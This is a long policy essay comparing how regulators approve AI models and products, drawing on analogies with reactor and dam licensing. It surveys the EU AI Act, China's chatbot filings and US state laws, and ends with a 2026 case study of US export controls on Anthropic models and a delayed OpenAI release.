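A regulator could give an AI developer something like a combined licence. Before training, the regulator would list the tests that the finished model must pass, and the developer could release the model if it passed them. This would make an expensive training run less risky. But engineers know fairly well how a finished reactor should behave, whereas a finished model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody thought to test for. The AI regulator would therefore need much more freedom than a nuclear regulator to add tests later,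 which would remove some of the certainty that makes a combined licence attractive.

The older reactor route also has an advantage for unfamiliar designs, because the company can start building before it has settled every detail. TerraPower chose that route in 2024 for a new type of reactor in Wyoming. Developing frontier AI is more like building a new type of reactor than building another copy of a standard plant.

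### Dams: a veto that expires after a year

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives American states a veto over many federal licences. A federal agency may not license a project that may discharge anything into federally protected waters until the state where the discharge begins has certified that the project will meet water-quality requirements. The rule covers dams, pipelines and many smaller projects. Some Native American tribes have the same power on their own land.

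A state can grant a certificate, refuse it or waive its right to decide. It can also attach conditions, which the federal agency must copy into its licence. If the state fails to act within "a reasonable period of time", which may not exceed one year, it waives that right. The state then loses its veto, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private and municipal dams, must still decide whether to license the dam.

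FERC should not read a waiver as a sign that the state found nothing wrong. EPA's *Economic Analysis for the Final Clean Water Act Section 401 Water Quality* (2023) notes that a state may waive its review because it lacks the staff to carry it out.

For most projects the deadline hardly matters. The EPA collected figures from 14 states and found that most decided within 60 to 90 days. North Carolina dealt with over 90% of about 2,250 applications in under 60 days. Only 32 took more than six months, and the state spent most of that time waiting for applicants to send more information. Refusals are rare. New York refused about eight requests a year out of roughly 4,000. States also reported very few refusals in a 31-state survey by ACWA, the association of state water regulators.

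Nobody knows how often states lose their veto by missing the deadline, because the EPA has no national count. Only Wisconsin gave the agency a figure for waivers. Over 30 years, the state certified 41 FERC-regulated dams, waived its review of 43 and refused none. The waiver figure doesn't separate deliberate waivers from missed deadlines, but it shows that a state with a veto may give it up about half the time.

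Hydropower projects take much longer than the average project. The Department of Energy cites an analysis of more than 100 FERC cases in which a state certificate typically took a year, but 17% took more than two years. States could exceed the one-year limit through a practice called withdraw-and-resubmit. The company withdrew its request shortly before the year ended and resubmitted it, and the state treated this as starting a new one-year period.

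A company might agree to withdraw and resubmit its request because the state could otherwise refuse the certificate. PacifiCorp, which owned several old dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California, had a further reason. Its licence had expired in 2006, but it could keep operating the dams under annual licences while it waited for a new one, and bringing them up to modern environmental standards would have been expensive. In 2010, PacifiCorp, the two states and other parties signed an agreement that aimed to remove the lower dams by 2020. The agreement required the company to keep withdrawing and resubmitting its requests in the meantime, which it did each year in a single one-page letter.

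The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the agreement. In 2012, it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their veto. FERC refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request with its own deadline. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the tribe. It held that PacifiCorp had never made a new request, because it had sent the same one again under a written agreement to delay, and that California and Oregon had therefore waived their right to decide. When the parties wrote their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state certificate, four of them for more than ten years.

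The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*. But the D.C. Circuit had left open how much a company must change a request before it counts as new. Later challenges to withdraw-and-resubmit have had mixed success, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposes Changes to Provide More Certainty*. Two other federal appeals courts refused to find a waiver in 2021 and 2022 because they saw too little evidence that the state had arranged the delay with the applicant.

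On December 2, 2026, the EPA (2026) announced a rule that forbids states to ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. The rule also lists the information every request must contain, so both sides know when the state's time limit starts. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). A lawsuit seems likely, because a group of state attorneys general said in comments on the proposal that the changes to the time limit were unlawful (California Attorney General).

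A strict deadline may lead to more refusals. If essential information is still missing after eleven months, a state that can't ask for more time must refuse, lose its veto or decide on poor evidence. Congress may also limit states' power to refuse. UA.News' *EPA limits states’ authority to block pipelines*, relaying a report in The Hill, describes a bill that would stop states from refusing a project that could meet the water-quality requirements with modifications.

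A similar deadline for AI would be easier to evade, because developers update their models often. A regulator that needed longer could suggest a small change to the model and treat the result as a new application. Developers might cooperate for the same reason PacifiCorp did, if the law let them keep selling the model during the review. A better rule would let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with published reasons, and would define in advance which changes to a model restart the review.

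### Do more agencies cause longer reviews?

Hydropower offers some of the best data on this question. A US federal licence takes more than six years on average, and Troutman Energy Report's *Department of Energy Issues Report on Hydropower Permitting* (2021) notes that the American process involves more agencies than those in the other countries compared. These facts alone do not show that the agencies cause the delay.

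Ulibarri (2017), in *Does collaboration affect the duration of environmental permitting processes?*, examined the relicensing of dams with a Cox proportional hazards model. This method estimates how each feature of a project changes its chance of getting a licence in the next month, if it doesn't have one yet. In simplified form,

chance in the next month = baseline chance × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

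where each x is a feature, such as the presence of an endangered species, and each b measures its effect. If exp(b) is 0.5 for endangered species, a project that affects one is half as likely to get its licence in any given month as a similar project that doesn't. Ulibarri's version also allows for differences between groups of projects that the listed features don't capture.

Ulibarri found no association between how closely the participants collaborated and how long a licence took. The time depended on endangered species, the type and generating capacity of the facility, and the licensing procedure. This is useful evidence that agencies can work together without slowing a decision, but the number of agencies is a separate matter because it doesn't determine how closely they collaborate.

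*Influence of project characteristics, regulatory pathways* (2022) covers 107 randomly selected hydropower projects. Projects with greater environmental complexity, such as the presence of endangered species, took significantly longer. The paper suggests that these projects may need more studies and involve more interested parties. If so, simply comparing projects that have many reviewers with projects that have few would be misleading.

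Suppose that easy projects take four years and difficult ones take eight, however many agencies review them. If three-quarters of the projects with many agencies are difficult, but only a quarter of those with few agencies are, the first group averages seven years and the second averages five. The extra agencies appear to add two years although they cause no delay. These numbers are invented, and the real effect of an extra agency could still be large, but neither hydropower study isolates it.

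The choice of procedure seems to affect how long licensing takes. FERC offers three procedures, and the Department of Energy found that the Integrated Licensing Process was the shortest and least variable. Troutman Energy Report says that this process holds both developers and regulators to a strict timetable. Some of its advantage may come from the kinds of project that use it. Even so, the finding gives lawmakers a reason to try a common timetable before they remove a reviewer whose expertise they need.

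Better evidence would come from comparing similar projects reviewed before and after a law added or removed an agency. The British medicines pathway may eventually allow a similar comparison for the timing of decisions, but companies choose whether to join it, and those with the simplest applications may be the most eager to do so.

Even a reliable estimate for dams would need adjusting for AI. FERC normally licenses a dam for 30 to 50 years, so a six-year review equals 15% of a 40-year licence, and an existing dam can usually keep running during the review. In the earlier example of sequential approvals, the hospital waited 210 days for its model. If a successor replaces that model after two years, the review takes up 29% of the model's useful life, and the hospital cannot use it during that time.

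## How AI laws in force divide approval

In early December 2026, a company could release a frontier model in the European Union or the United States without anyone's approval. China came closest to requiring approval. Products built on a model, such as diagnostic software, needed approval more often, but the body that approved the product usually had no authority over the model inside it.

### The European Union: no approval for the model

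The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a general-purpose model from the systems companies build on it. A system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot or a tool that reads scans.

Under the Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces, developers don't need permission to train or release a model. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

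The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Because the office is part of the Commission, the EU's limits on delegation to separate agencies matter less here. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. *Article 93* then lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

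This is a power to stop rather than an approval requirement, and a recall can't reach weights that people have already downloaded.

### High-risk systems and private assessors

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, border control and judging whether a person can repay a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

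Providers check their own systems in seven of the eight listed categories of use, including the one that covers credit scoring (Springlex, 2024). Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

Many products instead need a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company that a national authority has designated as an assessor. Under the amended Article 43, published on EUR-Lex, the maker follows the procedure in the law for its kind of product, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A company that sells software for reading scans would therefore deal with one notified body, which would apply both medical-device law and the AI Act.

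A notified body is the closest existing equivalent of an independent verification organisation with power to approve. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, so it could shop around for approval, as a polyarchy allows. Medical-device law limits this by forbidding manufacturers to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and by requiring them to disclose earlier refusals.

The Act mostly assigns supervision of high-risk systems after sale to national regulators that already know the sector. The European Commission's *Article 74* assigns AI in medical devices to the authority that already regulates those devices. Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services. A country can choose another authority in either case if it ensures coordination. Authorities that supervise banks under the euro area's joint system should also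 send the ECB any relevant information, but the ECB cannot veto the AI system.

Most of this does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. It postponed the high-risk requirements for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Until the product requirements apply, a diagnostic tool needs its medical-device certificate but no assessment under the AI Act.

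A system already on the market when the requirements take effect can usually stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company whose diagnostic tool runs on an old frontier model might therefore keep that model, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes, because switching would trigger a full assessment.

### When one company makes both the model and the system

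Regulating models and systems separately causes difficulty when one company makes both. A developer's chatbot is a system built on the developer's own model, so the AI Office could be examining the model while a national authority examines the chatbot.

The 2024 Act dealt with this by giving the AI Office powers over such systems, to avoid overlapping competences (*Recital 161*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). But the original wording of *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" without stating that these powers were exclusive.

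Since the Omnibus, the European Commission's *Article 75* has made the AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the Act when an AI system and the model it is built on come from the same company or from companies in the same group. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

Several kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company made everything:

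- AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure
- systems provided by banks and other financial institutions in connection with their services
- systems provided by police or border authorities, and systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the system's provider. It extends to a customer using the system only if that customer belongs to the provider's corporate group. A bank that buys a lending system from an outside developer therefore still answers to its own supervisor.

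A national authority that suspects a violation by a provider supervised by the AI Office can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. It must notify a national authority before banning or restricting a system in that authority's market, but it doesn't need the authority's consent. When a national authority is itself investigating a high-risk system and can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

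This clause grants exclusive authority only over duties under the AI Act, so data-protection authorities keep their own powers. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data-protection authority used such powers to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

The Omnibus also gave the Commission a small role in the advance approval of AI systems, though not of the models they are built on. If a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, as some biometric systems do, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must have a notified body carry it out on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This seems to let the Commission, rather than the developer, choose the assessor, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a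 lenient one.

### Approval by silence for real-world tests

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real patients or job applicants before completing the conformity assessment, if the national authority approves its test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the test as approved. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* explains that in a country whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence, the provider must wait for a decision.

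Several safeguards make the authority's silence less dangerous here than it would be for the release of a model. A test normally lasts no more than six months, participants must generally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. *Article 76* lets the authority suspend or end a test, or require changes to it, even after missing the deadline. When it does this or objects to a plan, it must give reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

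Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses. The Omnibus extended it to AI in medical devices and other products for which the AI Act applies alongside the product's own law. For cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow tests. The EUR-Lex version of Article 60a keeps many of Article 60's conditions but replaces the 30-day rule with a requirement that the provider and the authority agree on a plan. An authority that stays silent has not agreed, so its silence should mean that a test of an experimental self-driving car, for example, can't begin.

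### Too many supervisors?

Companies that make products containing AI have complained that they must satisfy two sets of rules. The dispute delayed the Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the list of products.

The legislators replied that the rules cover different dangers. The AI Act deals with bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the system, and in their view complements product law without duplicating it. But they conceded that the AI Act and the machinery law "might lead to overlaps". They removed machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Machine makers will then have one law to follow, but the Commission will have to keep two sets of AI requirements consistent.

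Medical devices stayed under both the AI Act and medical device law. The European Commission can still waive particular AI Act requirements where a product's own law protects people at least as well, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block its decision.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, pointed out that the assessment would have been a single procedure either way. It was more worried about the assessors, because notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can continue assessing medical AI. The Omnibus lets those already designated under product law assess AI requirements on certain conditions, but they must apply for the new designation by January 28, 2028. Where product law provides for it, they can use one application for both designations.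 Team-NB represents the businesses that would bear this burden, but a shortage of assessors would also cause delays for hospitals, even with a single procedure.

Having financial supervisors oversee banks' AI systems addresses much of the banks' worry about rival regulators, but those supervisors must learn to check AI systems for bias and accuracy. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* notes that each country may appoint several authorities. This can complicate the arrangement, because a company selling the same system in many countries may deal with quite different agencies.

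Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises a developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model, but a national authority supervises a small company that builds an equally risky tool on the same model. The AI Office is better placed to see a flaw that comes from the model, while a national authority may hear first from rejected job applicants. Whether the split works will depend on how quickly they share what they find.

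### China: filing with the internet regulator

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven national bodies issued jointly in July 2023. The lead body was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC.

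As written, Article 17 of China's generative AI rules is closer to a notification requirement than an approval requirement. An April 2023 draft required the security assessment before a service reached the public, but the final version does not specify when it must take place. The older algorithm rules it refers to require companies to file within ten working days of starting a service. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing, and those rules do not provide for automatic acceptance if it misses the deadline.

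The CAC has made the process much stricter in practice. Developers of public chatbots go through a separate filing for generative AI, in which officials test the model before it launches. Developers can't lawfully open a chatbot to the public until officials accept the filing, so it is in effect an approval. A national standard requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions about unsafe content, plus two smaller sets, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services.

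Chinese law may explain the milder name. The Interim Measures are ministry rules, and the Administrative Licensing Law generally prevents ministries from creating new licences through such rules. A new licence needs a higher source, such as a statute or a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet.

Under Article 23, if a statute or State Council regulation requires a licence from another regulator for a generative AI service, the company must get it. For example, a company whose software helps doctors make a diagnosis may have to register it as a medical device with the drug regulator.

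Neither Article 17 nor Article 23 makes the CAC filing a precondition for a sectoral permit, or vice versa. A company that offers AI diagnosis to the public may need both, and these articles let it apply in either order. The drug regulator could still ask for a filing number under its own rules, or might informally prefer to wait for one.

For apps that use someone else's model, the CAC's acceptance of that model is a partial precondition. Once the CAC has accepted the model, an app that connects to it through an API can go through a simpler registration with a local office, as 105 apps did in 2024. The local office can build on the earlier acceptance instead of repeating the same tests. This works best for questions about forbidden content, which are much the same in every app. It would work less well for medical accuracy, which depends on what the app does.

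The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A diagnostic tool used only by a hospital's doctors might therefore need device registration but no CAC filing. A bank's internal lending model probably wouldn't need a filing either.

### American states: disclosure without a licence

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Their requirements vary and include disclosure, incident reports and audits. None of the laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

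California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

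Developers must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If death or serious injury is imminent, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Releasing a model without the required report breaks the law, but a developer that publishes the report may release the model even if the findings are alarming.

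New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law puts the office that oversees them inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department could therefore learn of a flaw in a model and ask banks whether they use that model, but the law does not let it license the model.

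Illinois adds outside audits to this approach. If an auditor finds that a developer ignored its own safety plan, publicity or a penalty may follow. But the auditor can't keep a product off the market, as a European notified body can by refusing to issue a certificate. Congress could override all three state laws, but it had not done so by early December.

### A cleared product on an unapproved model

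Federal regulators approve some AI products under much older laws. The clearest example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that analyses medical images to help with diagnosis, normally as a medical device. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA examines what the device is for and how well it performs, but it doesn't require anyone to have approved the underlying model.

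In early 2025, for example, the FDA cleared a tool from Aidoc that flags scans with possible rib fractures. Aidoc built the tool on its own foundation model, a large model that can support many products. The clearance covered that use and did not license Aidoc to sell the model for other kinds of diagnosis. The case shows how the FDA separates a product from its model. But because Aidoc's model was designed for medical images, the case doesn't show how the agency would handle a frontier model that can also write computer viruses.

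A device maker generally needs a new clearance if it changes its software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without applying again. This helps if the maker controls the model. A maker that uses another developer's model through an API needs a contract that fixes the version, because the developer may change or retire the model on its own schedule.

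The FDA can act against an unsafe device, including by ordering a recall. But if it finds that a device fails because the underlying model presents uncertain answers as certain, it cannot stop banks or law firms from using that model. It can warn other agencies, which can use only the powers they already have.

### The hospital and the bank

Suppose a software company builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model and sells it to the hospital. In the EU, the AI Office oversees the model, and a notified body must approve the tool. From August 2028, the notified body will also check that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements, and the software company must have a written agreement with the model's developer to get the information and technical access it needs. In the United States, the FDA must clear the tool. Neither the notified body nor the FDA has to wait for the model to be approved, since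 no such approval exists.

The hospital might instead adapt a general chatbot for diagnosis. Under the EU Act, an organisation that changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to help by providing documentation, explaining known weaknesses and allowing tests. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

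American law depends more on what the developer claims. If a developer markets a chatbot for office work and a doctor types in a patient's symptoms, the FDA usually will not have approved it, and the doctor is responsible for the decision.

The bank needs no advance approval in either place. From December 2027, the provider of a system that decides on personal loans in the EU will have to assess the system itself. Who supervises that provider depends on who built the system:

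| Who provides the lending system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, using a bought model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| The model's developer | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
| Another software company | A national authority, probably the financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |

Conflicts between two bodies are most likely in the second row. Suppose the lending system rejects too many applicants from one region. The financial supervisor can order the bank to stop using it, but only the AI Office can use the AI Act to make the developer fix it. The supervisor can ask the AI Office to investigate and may wait four months to hear whether it will. Meanwhile, other banks may go on using the same system.

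American bank supervisors examine how a bank manages its models and suppliers, and can order it to stop an unsafe practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to reasons. A bank that can't explain a model's lending decisions may therefore be unable to use the model lawfully, even if no regulator has refused permission.

Neither system requires anyone to approve the model's use by forty banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, partly addresses this. European financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service. A frontier developer could be designated if enough banks came to depend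 on it. Like the British regime for critical third parties, this oversight covers only the supplier's work for financial firms.

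## Case study: United States review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government held back frontier models from two companies within two weeks, although no statute required its approval. It took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market with an export-control letter, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

The government was worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model to only about 50 organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On June 2, the company said it would extend access to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day.

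### What the executive order gives each agency

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, spreads the work across four departments:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), for the Department of War | Helps design the benchmark and the voluntary framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps design both; sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
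| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Helps design both; helps bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools |
| Commerce, through its standards institute | Gives advice on both |

The three departments responsible for the design must work together, but the order has no rule for breaking a deadlock between them. It also doesn't specify who runs the tests, and it never mentions CAISI, the Commerce unit that evaluates models. The Treasury's role concerns cybersecurity, and the order doesn't require it to assess how a model would affect jobs or the economy.

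The order allows 30 days for the review, while earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. The period ends when the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", possibly long before its public release. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for the choice. The order also doesn't require the government to reach a verdict, and it attaches no consequence to an unfavorable one.

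Under the order, "this section" does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer covers only one section, and another preserves the departments' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could comply with the order's wording and still use export controls ten days later. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have created a licensing requirement without a statute anyway, a limit that also applies to presidential preconditions. The order also gives developers no enforceable rights, so they can't rely on it to sue if a review runs past 30 days.

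### Anthropic: 18 days of export controls

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts, from public reports, that a US company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. This method let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

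Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company also disputed the danger because it considered the weaknesses minor and common to other developers' models.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg published this one on June 16. Lawfare describes the episode as the first time the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

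On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the remaining requirements, writing that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026).

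The government appears to have published no standard that the models had to meet before it lifted the controls. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) attributes the outcome to informal negotiations.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence in certain countries. Both apply only to exports, and it isn't obvious that a model answering a foreigner's question counts as one.

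Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. For users abroad, Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought Commerce didn't already have it.

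The government could reply that access lets a rival ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review considers the argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

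No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Export regulations let a company ask the head of Commerce's export bureau to reconsider a decision, but in this case that official's superior had signed the letter. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

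If the case had continued, *Loper Bright* would have helped Legion, and judges' deference on national security would have helped the government. Commerce could send a similar letter again, and its legality would be just as uncertain.

### OpenAI: a request instead of an order

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. He reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

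OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This delay doesn't match the procedure in the executive order. The order's 30 days come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the government's request delayed the later release to the public, for which the order sets no time limit. The departments also hadn't finished designing the framework, which was due by August 1. In July, HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the framework's procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished.

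The two cases differed in important ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Secretary of Commerce | The US government; OpenAI's statement named no department |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | None claimed, since OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within Commerce, or a lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal against |
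| Length of restriction | 18 days | 12 days |

In Anthropic's case, the department with only an advisory role under the executive order made the decision. The NSA Director's power to designate covered models had no visible role in either case.

### Reasons for acting quickly

The administration says its policy is voluntary and balances keeping America's lead in AI with protecting critical infrastructure. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

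The June letter also has a reasonable security justification. Once people know how to bypass a model's safeguards, they can use it to attack hospitals or power companies the same day, while a regulation takes months to write and a statute can take years to pass. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

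Some secrecy is reasonable too, because attackers might learn the bypass from a detailed public explanation. Vague rules can also be useful while officials are still learning what to look for. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes George Ng, an AI company's technology chief, who argues that a voluntary process gives officials and developers time to work out which capabilities deserve scrutiny.

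But this argument best supports a short emergency stop, after which the government explains itself. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, attackers could have switched to those models. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. The government recognised this drawback on June 26, when it approved the model for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. If Anthropic did fix the problem, the government could then have published its reasons without helping anyone exploit it.

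### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case against the government. He argues that the president now controls the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and that this amounts to licensing. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was not really voluntary.

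Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main worry is that, without public rules, the White House could abuse this power by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review. Several bills would replace the present practice.

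Part of the charge fits Anthropic's history with the government. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record behind those actions "slim". Just Security reported speculation that the June letter was part of the same dispute. The timing makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove a motive, and the government also restricted OpenAI's model in the same month.

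"Licensing" describes the Anthropic case fairly well. For 18 days the company needed the government's permission to serve foreign users, and in practice it couldn't serve Americans without also serving foreign users. The word fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused, though refusing may have been risky. Companies sometimes limit a release for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, but Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that OpenAI would have chosen this delay on its own.

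*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025), which predates both cases, makes a broader criticism: presidents increasingly regulate the American economy with powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Courts defer heavily to presidents on foreign affairs, and the line between foreign and domestic matters is blurry, so a president can avoid much of the judicial scrutiny that ordinary regulation gets. Meyer and Sitaraman find the result less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary administrative law. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, they blame it partly on inaction and polarisation in Congress, and they reject the idea that a president's decision is automatically democratic.

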